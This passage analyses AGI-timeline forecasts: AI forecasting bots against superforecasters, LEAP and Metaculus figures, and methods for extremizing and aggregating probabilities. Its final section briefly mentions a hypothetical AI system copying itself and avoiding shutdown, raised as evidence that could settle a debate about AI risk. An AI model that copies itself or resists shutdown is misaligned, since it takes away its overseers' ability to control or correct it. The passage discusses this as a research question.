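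Even a good record within the field can go out of date in months. Cotra did well in the contest for 2025, but her first forecast for 2026 proved too low within weeks. Todd had split the difference between two trends and underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores rise. He thinks he corrected these errors by the end of 2025, after which his forecasts improved. If other forecasters learn in the same way, weights based on their 2025 scores will partly reflect habits they have since dropped.

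Seed questions about benchmarks may also test the wrong skill. Someone who is good at extrapolating test scores may have no special insight into how quickly companies reorganise around AI, which also affects when transformative AI arrives. Hanea and colleagues compare using seed questions from a neighbouring field to transfer learning (reusing a machine-learning system trained on one task for another), but with far less data. Choosing experts on transformative AI by their benchmark forecasts is an example of this approach. It's reasonable, and probably better than using geopolitical forecasts, but no one has checked the results against outcomes.

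### AI forecasters

Language models can answer hundreds of questions a season, so they build up forecasting records much faster than people do. Their records on routine questions are now very good. In Metaculus's tournaments, the bot team scored −20.0 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Neither of the last two gaps was statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that make such agents, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

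The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result. In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions are generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on these questions Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute considers this significant because such questions often call for judgement about novel, one-off events.

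Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, though the company sells the forecasts of human superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter. It points out that anyone can look up base rates for two of the institute's example market questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a high rank may partly reflect copying. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

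The dispute over parity concerns questions that resolve soon, and AI systems have already done worse on one other type of question. Alexander reports that the institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to expect gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the best superforecasters on such questions.

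The evidence on forecasts of AI progress is limited and unfavourable. Alexander writes that leading forecasters, both AI and human, have underestimated this progress, but his example is the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem, a single question with unclear resolution rules.

But there are reasons to expect other forecasts to lean the same way. Metaculus instructs its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most tournament questions, and a developer who tunes a bot on tournament scores will tend to keep it, but it would have pushed forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2022 in the wrong direction. Language models also learn about AI from text written before they existed, so their picture of what AI can do starts out of date, and they may not fully correct it from a news search. If bots built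 on the same few models share these biases, choosing the ten best bots will not remove them.

A direct test would score the bots separately on questions about AI. Metaculus broke down its spring results by format, and the bots did slightly better than the professionals on numerical questions and slightly worse on the others. AI was one of 17 subjects in the tournament. If the 99 questions that both teams answered had been spread evenly across those subjects, about six would have concerned AI, far too few to tell whether the bots were better or worse at forecasting progress in AI.

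## What happens when extremizing is applied to a forecast of when AGI will arrive?

Even with good forecasters, an analyst still has to combine their answers. For AGI, those answers are probability distributions over arrival dates, and the groups that publish them define AGI differently.

### What the current forecasts predict

In the survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

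The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80%. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A panel could vote years after the technology arrives, or never agree that it has arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question for a related confusion. LEAP asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, but reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Extremizing 23% to 8% might make sense for a probability, but not for a predicted share of votes.

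The spring survey also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The average expert gave a 35% chance that it would at least match a "technology of the millennium". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of this category, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. So the same experts think transformative AI by 2040 is more likely than a vote for AGI by 2039, which has about a 20% chance.

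In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The question has four conditions, which Longterm Wiki lists as a Turing test, robotic abilities, and high scores on MMLU and on APPS, a programming benchmark. The robotics condition makes the event harder to achieve than LEAP's, which leaves out physical work, but the benchmark conditions make it much easier. The median has also moved a great deal, from 50 years away in 2020 to the year 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

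The AI 2027 team forecasts a more demanding milestone than LEAP's, and an earlier arrival. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, a condition that LEAP's question lacks.

Leaders of AI companies mostly give dates without probabilities. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in January 2025 expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it within two to three, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. The annual *State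 of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the prediction.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | First system to meet four test conditions | Median November 2030 |
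| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Averaging these rows would mix disagreement about AI with disagreement about what the words mean. Extremizing would also push the forecasts further apart, because it moves each one away from 50%. With a factor of 2, it raises the Metaculus forecast for October 2036 from 75% to 90% and lowers LEAP's forecast for 2039 from 20% to 6%.

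### Extremizing a distribution over dates

LEAP's figure of 20% comes from multiplying its two answers. An 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100, times a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if so, is 20%. The same multiplication gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Here is what an extremizing factor of 2 does to them with two different pivots:

| By the end of | Implied forecast | Pivot of 50% | Pivot of 5% |
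|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 6% | 54% |
| 2050 | 40% | 31% | 89% |
| 2065 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 2099 | 80% | 94% | 99.7% |

These numbers only illustrate the effect of each choice. Nobody has fitted a factor of 2 to AGI forecasts, and multiplying one median by another is a rough way to combine a panel's answers.

With a pivot of 50%, extremizing narrows the distribution around its median. The median arrival date stays at about 2057, if we interpolate linearly between the points in the table, while the middle half of the distribution shrinks from 2042–2091 to 2048–2071. The aggregate forecast gives a lower probability that AGI arrives soon and a higher probability that it arrives this century.

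A 5% pivot moves the whole forecast earlier than a 50% pivot does. The log odds of 5% are −2.94, and extremizing by a factor of 2 subtracts them in full. The resulting log odds are therefore 2.94 higher than with a 50% pivot, which multiplies the odds by 19.

A lower starting probability leads to a higher final one because forecasters who started from 5% must have seen strong evidence for AGI by 2039 to get to 20%, while those who started from 50% must have seen evidence against it.

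Neither pivot is plausible for every date in the table, though. Using a 50% pivot for both 2039 and 2099 implies that, before seeing any evidence, the forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039 and no chance of arriving in the following 60 years. Using a 5% pivot for both dates also implies no chance of arrival in those 60 years. Extremizing a distribution over dates requires a pivot that rises with the date.

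The result also depends on the order of the calculation, even with the same forecast, factor and 50% pivot. An analyst could extremize LEAP's two answers separately and then multiply them. The 80% becomes 94%, and the 25%, 50% and 75% become 10%, 50% and 90%. That gives 9% by 2039, 47% by 2050 and 85% by 2065, so the 2050 forecast rises from 40% to 47%, whereas the first method lowered it to 31%. The analyst could also extremize the chance for each year. A 20% chance over the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 is about 1.7% a year, which a factor of 2 lowers to 0.03% a year, or 0.4% over the whole period.

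### Where a pivot could come from

The pivot for someone with no information depends on how they divide up the possibilities, so it need not be 50%. LEAP's figures give a 20% chance to each of five outcomes: AGI by 2039, in 2040 to 2050, in 2051 to 2065, in 2066 to 2099, and later or never. Someone who started by treating these five as equally likely would have a pivot of 20% for AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and so on. The forecast would equal the pivot at every date, so extremizing by any factor would change nothing.

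Another source is the history of attempts. The rule that gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) for a coin can treat each year as a trial. After n years without AGI, the chance of getting through one more is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying this for m years in a row cancels most of the terms, so the chance that AGI arrives within m years is

$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

The starting year is a matter of judgement. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, gives 70 years without AGI. Someone who thinks that only modern deep learning could ever have succeeded might count from 2012, which gives 14. The table applies both pivots to LEAP's implied forecast, again with a factor of 2:

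| By the end of | Forecast | Pivot, counting from 1956 | Result | Pivot, counting from 2012 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 15% | 25% | 46% | 7% |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% | 57% | 62% | 22% |
| 2065 | 60% | 35% | 80% | 72% | 46% |
| 2099 | 80% | 51% | 94% | 83% | 77% |

At every date, counting from 1956 raises the forecast and counting from 2012 lowers it. The choice of starting year is open to dispute, and the rule also treats a year of research in 1960 as equal to one in 2026, when researchers have vastly more computing power.

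A pivot that rises with the date can also make AGI less likely to arrive by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Suppose a crowd thinks AGI will come either soon or not for a long time, and gives 38% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. With the pivots that count from 1956, extremizing by a factor of 2 turns these into 67% and 57%.

An earlier forecast of the same question could serve as the pivot, because it reflects what people believed before the latest evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters now imply about 40% by 2047. If we ignore the differences in wording and forecasters, extremizing 40% away from 20.5% by a factor of 2 gives 63%, compared with 31% from a pivot of 50%.

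But superforecasters raised their forecasts after seeing much the same evidence, several years of rapid public progress in AI, so they had little separate information for extremizing to recover.

A survey could instead ask careful people without special knowledge for a quick forecast and treat it as the starting point from which the experts moved. As a rough illustration, LEAP's public sample in 2025 gave a 22% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium by 2040, and its experts gave 32%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 moves the experts' forecast to 44% if the pivot is the public's 22%, and to 18% if the pivot is 50%. But members of the public may simply hold different views from experts, and there is no evidence that an AI researcher would have said 22% before learning about AI.

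These pivots are all defensible. They put the extremized chance of AGI by 2039 between 6% and 25%, or at 54% with a flat pivot of 5%, compared with the crowd's own forecast of 20%. An analyst who extremizes that forecast is mostly reporting a personal view of how likely AGI seemed before the evidence, though the result looks like a statistical correction.

### Different evidence or different models

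The case for extremizing assumes that forecasters disagree because they have seen different evidence. If so, they should agree once they share it. But forecasters can also disagree about how the world works, and then the same facts lead them to different conclusions.

Both kinds appear in the reasons LEAP's experts gave for their forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues found that people with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's remark, while those with low forecasts generally didn't mention it. Sharing the remark could have changed some minds. But many also thought that language models could never do the original thinking required, and another fact about recent progress would be unlikely to settle that question.

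The experts' views on general progress look more like a disagreement over models, since two of them judged roughly the same years very differently. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the past three years' progress "qualitatively immense".

If half of a group of forecasters gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive by some date and the other half gives 2%, the mean forecast is 46% and the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to a probability of 30%. Extremizing that 30% away from 50% by a factor of 2 lowers it to 16%.

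The 16% is right if both camps started from 50% and have separate evidence that can be added together. The result is well below 50% because the sceptics' evidence is stronger in log odds (−3.9 against +2.2). If both camps started from 5% instead, the same calculation gives 78%, because the sceptics moved down only a little from there while the optimists moved up a lot.

The 46% is right if one camp has the correct model and the other is mistaken. With a probability w that the optimists are right, the chance of AGI is

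$$P = 0.90\,w + 0.02\,(1-w)$$

and w = 0.5 gives 46%. No evidence is missing from this average, so there is nothing for extremizing to restore. The size of each camp is a poor guide to w, though, since a theory doesn't become truer when more people in a sample hold it.

The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it updates consistently on new evidence. Suppose some development is twice as likely if AGI is coming by the date as it is otherwise. If it happens, both camps double their odds, which raises their probabilities to 94.7% and 3.9%. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, but the average of their probabilities rises only from 46% to 49%, whereas doubling the odds of that average would give 63%.

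This objection to the mean disappears if the analyst also updates the weights. The optimists thought the news 1.86 times as likely as the sceptics did, because they thought AGI was coming. By Bayes' theorem, their weight should rise from 50% to 65%. The weighted mean of the new forecasts is then 63%, so averaging probabilities is consistent too. The geometric mean stays consistent only if the weights never change, which is a strange rule when evidence should help settle the dispute.

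The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the sceptics said 0.1% instead of 2%, it would fall from 30% to 9%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only to 45%. A camp could therefore nearly override the other forecasters just by being overconfident.

The next table gives the expected log score (lower is better) of each aggregate under two assumptions about the true probability:

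| True probability | Mean (46%) | Geometric mean of odds (30%) | Extremized (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, because one camp's model is right | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 16%, because the evidence is separate and the pivot is 50% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The geometric mean is 0.06 worse than the best choice in both cases. Extremizing is 0.26 worse if the camps disagree over models, and the arithmetic mean is 0.21 worse if they disagree over evidence. Someone who can't tell which kind of disagreement it is has a decent reason to use the geometric mean without extremizing it.

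Several signs suggest that forecasters disagree about AGI more because they use different models than because they have different private information. In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion barely moved the two sides' views on AI risk. If private information were the main cause, forecasts in LEAP should also differ between professions, since people inside AI companies know things that economists don't. But when Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The groups were small, so this test could have missed modest differences.

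Forecasters who agree may not have separate evidence either. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest reason they all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people rethinking their timelines because of the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Averaging these people's forecasts and extremizing the result would count one report many times.

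### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

LEAP has measured how much experts disagree with one another compared with how unsure each of them is. For questions with numerical answers, it asked each person for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, and estimated a whole distribution from them. Mixing everyone's distributions together gives a pooled distribution. If expert i has mean μ<sub>i</sub> and variance σ<sub>i</sub>², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of an equally weighted pool of N experts is

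$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Across LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to the first term, uncertainty within experts, and 51% to the second, disagreement between them. Among the public, only 37% came from uncertainty within individuals, so members of the public were surer of their own answers, relative to how much they disagreed with each other, than experts were.

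If disagreement among experts accounts for half of the pool's variance, the pool's standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. For example, the median expert's middle range for the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 was 8% to 35%, while the pooled range was 6.9% to 46.1%, about 1.4 times as wide.

LEAP reports AGI dates as the forecasts of a median expert. If the same split applies to them, the 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 would widen to about 37 years in a pooled distribution. The first surveys didn't ask for an AGI date, so the split for AGI dates could be different. Still, accounting for disagreement over models widens the range of dates, while extremizing from 50% narrows it.

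The split cannot show whether the experts disagree because they have different evidence or because they hold different theories, since both add to the second term in the same way. An analyst could find out by letting the panel share its evidence and measuring the second term again. Disagreement that came from different evidence should shrink.

### How surveys and forecasting sites combine dates

None of the main published aggregates uses extremizing. LEAP reports medians, except on questions about scenarios, where it uses averages so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Metaculus publishes its recency-weighted median. Lifland and colleagues give their individual forecasts without combining them.

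The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It usually combined the forecasts by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and taking the mean probability across the curves at each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and preferred the median, though with very low confidence that it was an improvement. One advantage of the median is that it gives the same result whether the analyst combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

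He could not use the geometric mean of odds, because for nearly every year many researchers' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A single probability of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%. Capping extreme answers avoids this, but then the cap largely determines the result. The ordinary mean was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean that treats every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%.

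The wording of the questions mattered more than any of this. Half of the questions about full automation asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the rest asked the same about every *occupation*. With the original method, the date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. Predictions were also later when the question asked for the probability by a fixed year instead of the year for a fixed probability. Extremizing from 50% cannot correct the 63-year gap between the two medians because it leaves both unchanged.

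The researchers disagreed so much about the automation of occupations that using the median instead of the mean had the same effect as extremizing the mean away from 50% by a factor of about 2. Their mean probability of full automation within 20 years was 12.3%, and their median was 2%. For 50 years, the mean was 24.7% and the median was 10%, which gives about the same factor.

An analyst who applies a factor of 2 to the median therefore makes nearly the same adjustment twice. Using the median lowers the 50-year forecast from 24.7% to 10%, and extremizing then lowers it to 1.2%, although about one researcher in seven had given a chance of 60% or more.

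## What can replace past outcomes when there are none to learn from?

An analyst who wants to extremize a forecast of AGI needs a factor and a pivot, but cannot estimate either from resolved questions. Researchers have tried to estimate them from the pattern of the forecasts or from an extra question that each forecaster answers. Others have looked for questions that resolve sooner and bear on the distant one.

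### What the spread of the forecasts shows

The regularized Bayesian aggregator, which did well on the Good Judgment Project's questions, needs only one forecast from each person on a single question. Ville Satopää based it on the fact that there is a limit to how much people can disagree when they interpret their evidence correctly. Their forecasts all stay near the prior if each of them knows little, and if each knows a lot, they must know many of the same things because there is a limited amount to know.

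In the model, each person has a share γ of all the evidence. In a large crowd, two people must on average have at least γ² of it in common, so each has at most γ − γ² that the other lacks. Converting to probit scores divides this by 1 − γ, so the variance of the crowd's scores is at most

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma} = \gamma$$

A share cannot exceed 1, so the variance cannot either unless some of it comes from noise. This sets a minimum for the noise. The aggregator then weighs the possible ways of dividing the disagreement between noise and separate evidence.

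If half of a crowd gave AGI a 90% chance and half gave it 2%, the variance would be about 2.8, nearly three times the maximum. The aggregator would have to attribute much of that gap to noise. But noise in this model means random reactions to irrelevant things, which cancel out in a large crowd. The model doesn't account for a mistaken theory of AI, which would not cancel out.

*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* reports that the method improved the Brier score by about 20% over simple averaging and by 10% to 25% over other common methods. Almost all of the gain came from better calibration. The forecasts came from the IARPA-sponsored tournament, so they concerned world politics. The method later did slightly worse than the plain average on 25-year forecasts, which were also about world politics.

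The user still has to supply the pivot. Satopää's software manual, *Calculate the Revealed Aggregator of Probability Predictions*, gives an example in which five people forecast 50%, 31%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. These forecasts are evidence against the event if the prior was 50%, but evidence for it if the prior was 10%. The software also accepts a range of priors, but someone has to choose that range.

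Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the average forecast from a question's third day as the prior, because forecasters had probably seen much the same evidence by then. The results were very similar to those with a prior of 50%. They suspect that the forecasters' real priors would work better, and they recommend that forecasters first look for a base rate and then adjust it. A survey that recorded both the base rate and the adjusted forecast would get its prior from the forecasters instead of the analyst.

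For distant questions, they recommend the simpler approach of giving everyone the relevant base rates and then averaging the probit scores without extremizing, since people are often about equally ignorant of the far future. But an unprecedented event has no base rate to give them, and no version of the method can detect a bias that the whole crowd shares.

### The shape of the forecasts

Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for a minority that knows something the majority does not. If most people are near 30% and a few are near 95%, the distribution of forecasts has a long tail on the high side. Their formula adds a term for this to ordinary recalibration:

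$$\log\frac{t}{1-t} = a\,\log\frac{m}{1-m} + b + c\,\sqrt[3]{s}$$

Here m is the mean forecast and s is the excess skewness, which measures how lopsided the forecasts are compared with a standard distribution with the same mean and variance. Forecasts with a low mean are lopsided anyway because they cannot go below 0%, so the comparison is necessary.

Suppose 80% of a crowd forecasts 30% and the rest forecast 95%, for a mean of 43%. With the values that Powell and colleagues fitted to the Good Judgment Project's questions, recalibration without the extra term lowers the forecast to 20%. Adding the extra term raises it to 86%, because informed minorities had usually been right on those questions.

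On 462 geopolitical events, the average Brier score on held-out questions was 0.098 for the plain mean, 0.061 for the recalibrated mean and 0.046 with the skew term. On 500 general-knowledge statements, it was 0.107 for the recalibrated mean and 0.098 with the skew term. Neither set tests forecasts of technology.

The method needs no extra question, but its three coefficients must be estimated from resolved questions. Powell and colleagues advise using at least 30 of these, with at least 30 forecasts each. The coefficient c reflects whether minorities have been right before, which nobody knows for AGI.

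Borrowing the geopolitical coefficients could produce very large errors. In the earlier example, three quarters of the crowd give an event 2% and the rest give it 40%, for a mean of 11.5%. Crowds with a mean this low and a variance this high are normally even more skewed, so the excess skewness is negative and the formula lowers the forecast to about 0.0002%. If the event happened, that forecast's log score would be 13.0, compared with 2.2 for the mean (lower is better).

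### Predicting other people's answers

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to recognise an informed minority without past outcomes. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people gave than the crowd predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). They all know that 90% of people would say "yes" if it were the capital, and that 60% would say "yes" if it were not, because it is the state's best-known city. They also start out thinking both possibilities are equally likely. Someone inclined to say "yes" then gives "yes" a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to agree. Someone inclined to say "no" gives "yes" a 20% probability and expects 66% of people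 to say "yes".

| Own answer | Share of the crowd | Predicted share saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40% | 66% |
| Whole crowd | 100% | 73% |

The crowd predicted that 27% would say "no", but 40% did, so the rule picks "no" even though most people said "yes". The rule works because everyone predicts a "yes" share between 60% and 90%, while the actual share must be either 60% or 90%.

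Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, note that Prelec and his co-authors proved the rule's value for large enough groups. The proof assumes that people understand how others would answer in each case. If 40% of a panel expected AGI by 2045 but the panel had predicted that only 27% would, the optimists might have better evidence, or the panellists might have misjudged who else was on the panel.

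Other methods apply the same idea to probabilities. Minimal pivoting, which Asa Palley and Jack Soll introduced in 2019, moves the average forecast away from the average prediction of others' forecasts by the distance between the two. If people say 30% on average but expect others to say 35%, the result is 25%. Predictions of others rely more on information that everyone has, so moving away from them reduces the weight of that information. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* instead gives more weight to people whose own forecast differs most from what they expect others to say.

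Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, use these predictions to estimate the pivot. Someone with no private evidence states the shared prior, and has no reason to expect others to be higher or lower on average. Someone with evidence for the event expects others to have some of it too, but fewer reasons than she has, so her prediction of their average lies between the prior and her own forecast. If F is a person's forecast and M is her prediction of the average, a straight line through the answers gives

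$$M = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F \quad\text{and the prior is}\quad \frac{\beta_0}{1-\beta_1}$$

because that is where the two are equal. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 40% and 60%, and expect others to average 25%, 35% and 45%. The line has an intercept of 15% and a slope of 0.5, so the estimated prior is 30%. Extremizing the average of 40% by a factor of 2 gives 51% from this pivot and 31% from a pivot of 50%.

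They tested the method on 908 tasks, mostly true-or-false statements about science. The rest concerned state capitals, the prices of artworks and American football trivia. Moving the average forecast away from 50% pushed it toward the right answer in 69% of tasks, and moving it away from the estimated prior did so in 77%. With factors of 2.5 and 3, using the estimated prior instead of 50% as the pivot improved the average Brier score by 0.056 and 0.066. The median improvement was at most 0.002, so most of the gain came from a minority of tasks, mainly those where the average forecast was close to 50%. The method clearly helped on science and state capitals but made little difference on art and football.

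Every task had an answer that somebody already knew, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of the future and no evidence about forecasts of technology. Peker and Wilkening also took their range of extremizing factors from Baron and colleagues, who had fitted it to geopolitical outcomes. Peker and Wilkening's method therefore sets the pivot without past outcomes but still relies on them for the factor.

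They describe a case in which the method extremizes in the wrong direction, when people learn a lot from the evidence about what others will say but little about the event. They expect this to be rare. It may be more common for AGI, where someone who reads a widely discussed report on AI progress learns a good deal about what other forecasters will say next month and much less about 2045.

### What theory can guarantee

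These methods all assume something about how the experts' information is related. Theorists have asked what an analyst can guarantee without such assumptions. They measure each rule for combining forecasts by its regret, which is how much worse it does in the worst case than someone who has all the experts' information and knows how it is related.

Pan, Chen and Kong consider two experts who each recommend launching a product now or waiting. They define regret as the loss in the probability of choosing correctly. If the experts' information can be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.5, and always following the first expert guarantees a regret of at most 0.5. Asking each expert to predict the other's recommendation does not help.

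Asking two experts to predict each other's recommendations can help if their evidence is independent given the outcome. A rule that has to give a definite answer can then follow the expert who better predicts the other, which cuts regret from 0.5 to 0.33. But tossing a coin when the experts disagree gives a regret of 0.25 without any predictions, and no rule that uses predictions can guarantee less. If the experts are also equally well informed and always change their recommendation when their evidence changes, predictions cut regret only from 0.1716 to 0.1673.

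Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study probability forecasts scored by squared error. With no restriction on how two experts' information is related, the best guarantee comes from ignoring both forecasts and always forecasting 50%. The earlier example of two experts who each see one random bit shows why. Their forecasts contain no information about the answer, and their predictions of each other's forecasts wouldn't either.

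Regret can be much lower if the two forecasters' evidence is independent given the state of the world. A weighted sum of their log odds then has a regret of at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0234. This supports combining forecasts in log odds, but only when forecasters have such independent evidence, which AI forecasters mostly lack.

### Paying people to predict another group

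Forecasters have little incentive to work hard on a question whose outcome they will never see. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 to provide one. Two skilled groups work on the same question without contact, and each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's. Since the groups cannot coordinate, her best strategy is usually to forecast the question itself carefully.

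In one experiment, people forecast events that would resolve soon. Those paid by reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those paid according to the outcomes, and both groups did better than a comparison group with neither incentive. The researchers also used the method to estimate how many deaths different Covid-19 policies would prevent, which no single outcome could reveal.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, including those on AI, but the outcomes that would test the method are decades away.

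Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that both groups share. If the evidence points to log odds of T and both groups are off by s, each group expects the other to say T + s, and saying so earns the highest reward. It also discourages anyone who notices the error from correcting it. Suppose someone in 2022 had thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was 40% likely, but expected the other group to say 2.3%, as the superforecasters did. These are her expected penalties under squared error:

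| What she reports | Scored against the other group | Scored against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, her own view | 0.142 | 0.240 |
| 2.3%, the other group's view | 0 | 0.382 |

Scoring against the outcome rewards her for saying what she believes, while reciprocal scoring rewards her for repeating the mistake.

### Own views and predictions of the panel

A survey that asks people to predict a panel's answers must keep those predictions separate from their own views. LEAP's question about progress by 2030 did not, so Murphy and colleagues first reported 23% as the chance of rapid progress, when it was the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid". They corrected this after readers objected in November 2025.

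Consider someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. She also thinks "rapid" will be the most common choice with a probability of 90% in the first case and 20% in the second. Her answers to three similar-sounding questions differ:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
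| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 34% |

The third answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%, which is the best answer under squared error. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% to the third question would imply that she gives rapid progress only a 5% chance. Nobody can make this correction for the real panel, because the survey didn't ask how reliable people thought the panel would be. At least one respondent said he had answered the first question by mistake.

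The survey asks about the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas the votes can be counted. A stubborn panellist's prediction of his colleagues' votes can also be informative when his own view is not. But someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is an even bet, or may think the panel will vote almost at random. Asking separately about rapid progress and about the panel's vote would solve the problem. If LEAP also asked each person to predict the panel's current average, it would have the data for Peker and Wilkening's method, and could test the method on the AI questions that resolve first.

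### Near-term questions as tests of long-run views

Another approach is to find questions that will resolve soon and whose answers should change people's views about the distant future. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, while all 11 concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

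The discussion barely narrowed the gap. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said something other than the arguments had moved them. The two sides could summarise each other's positions well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views, though theoretical arguments had not, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Otherwise the sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's top questions were about research on aligning AI with human intentions, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek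 power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, though often debated, seemed unlikely to change many minds.

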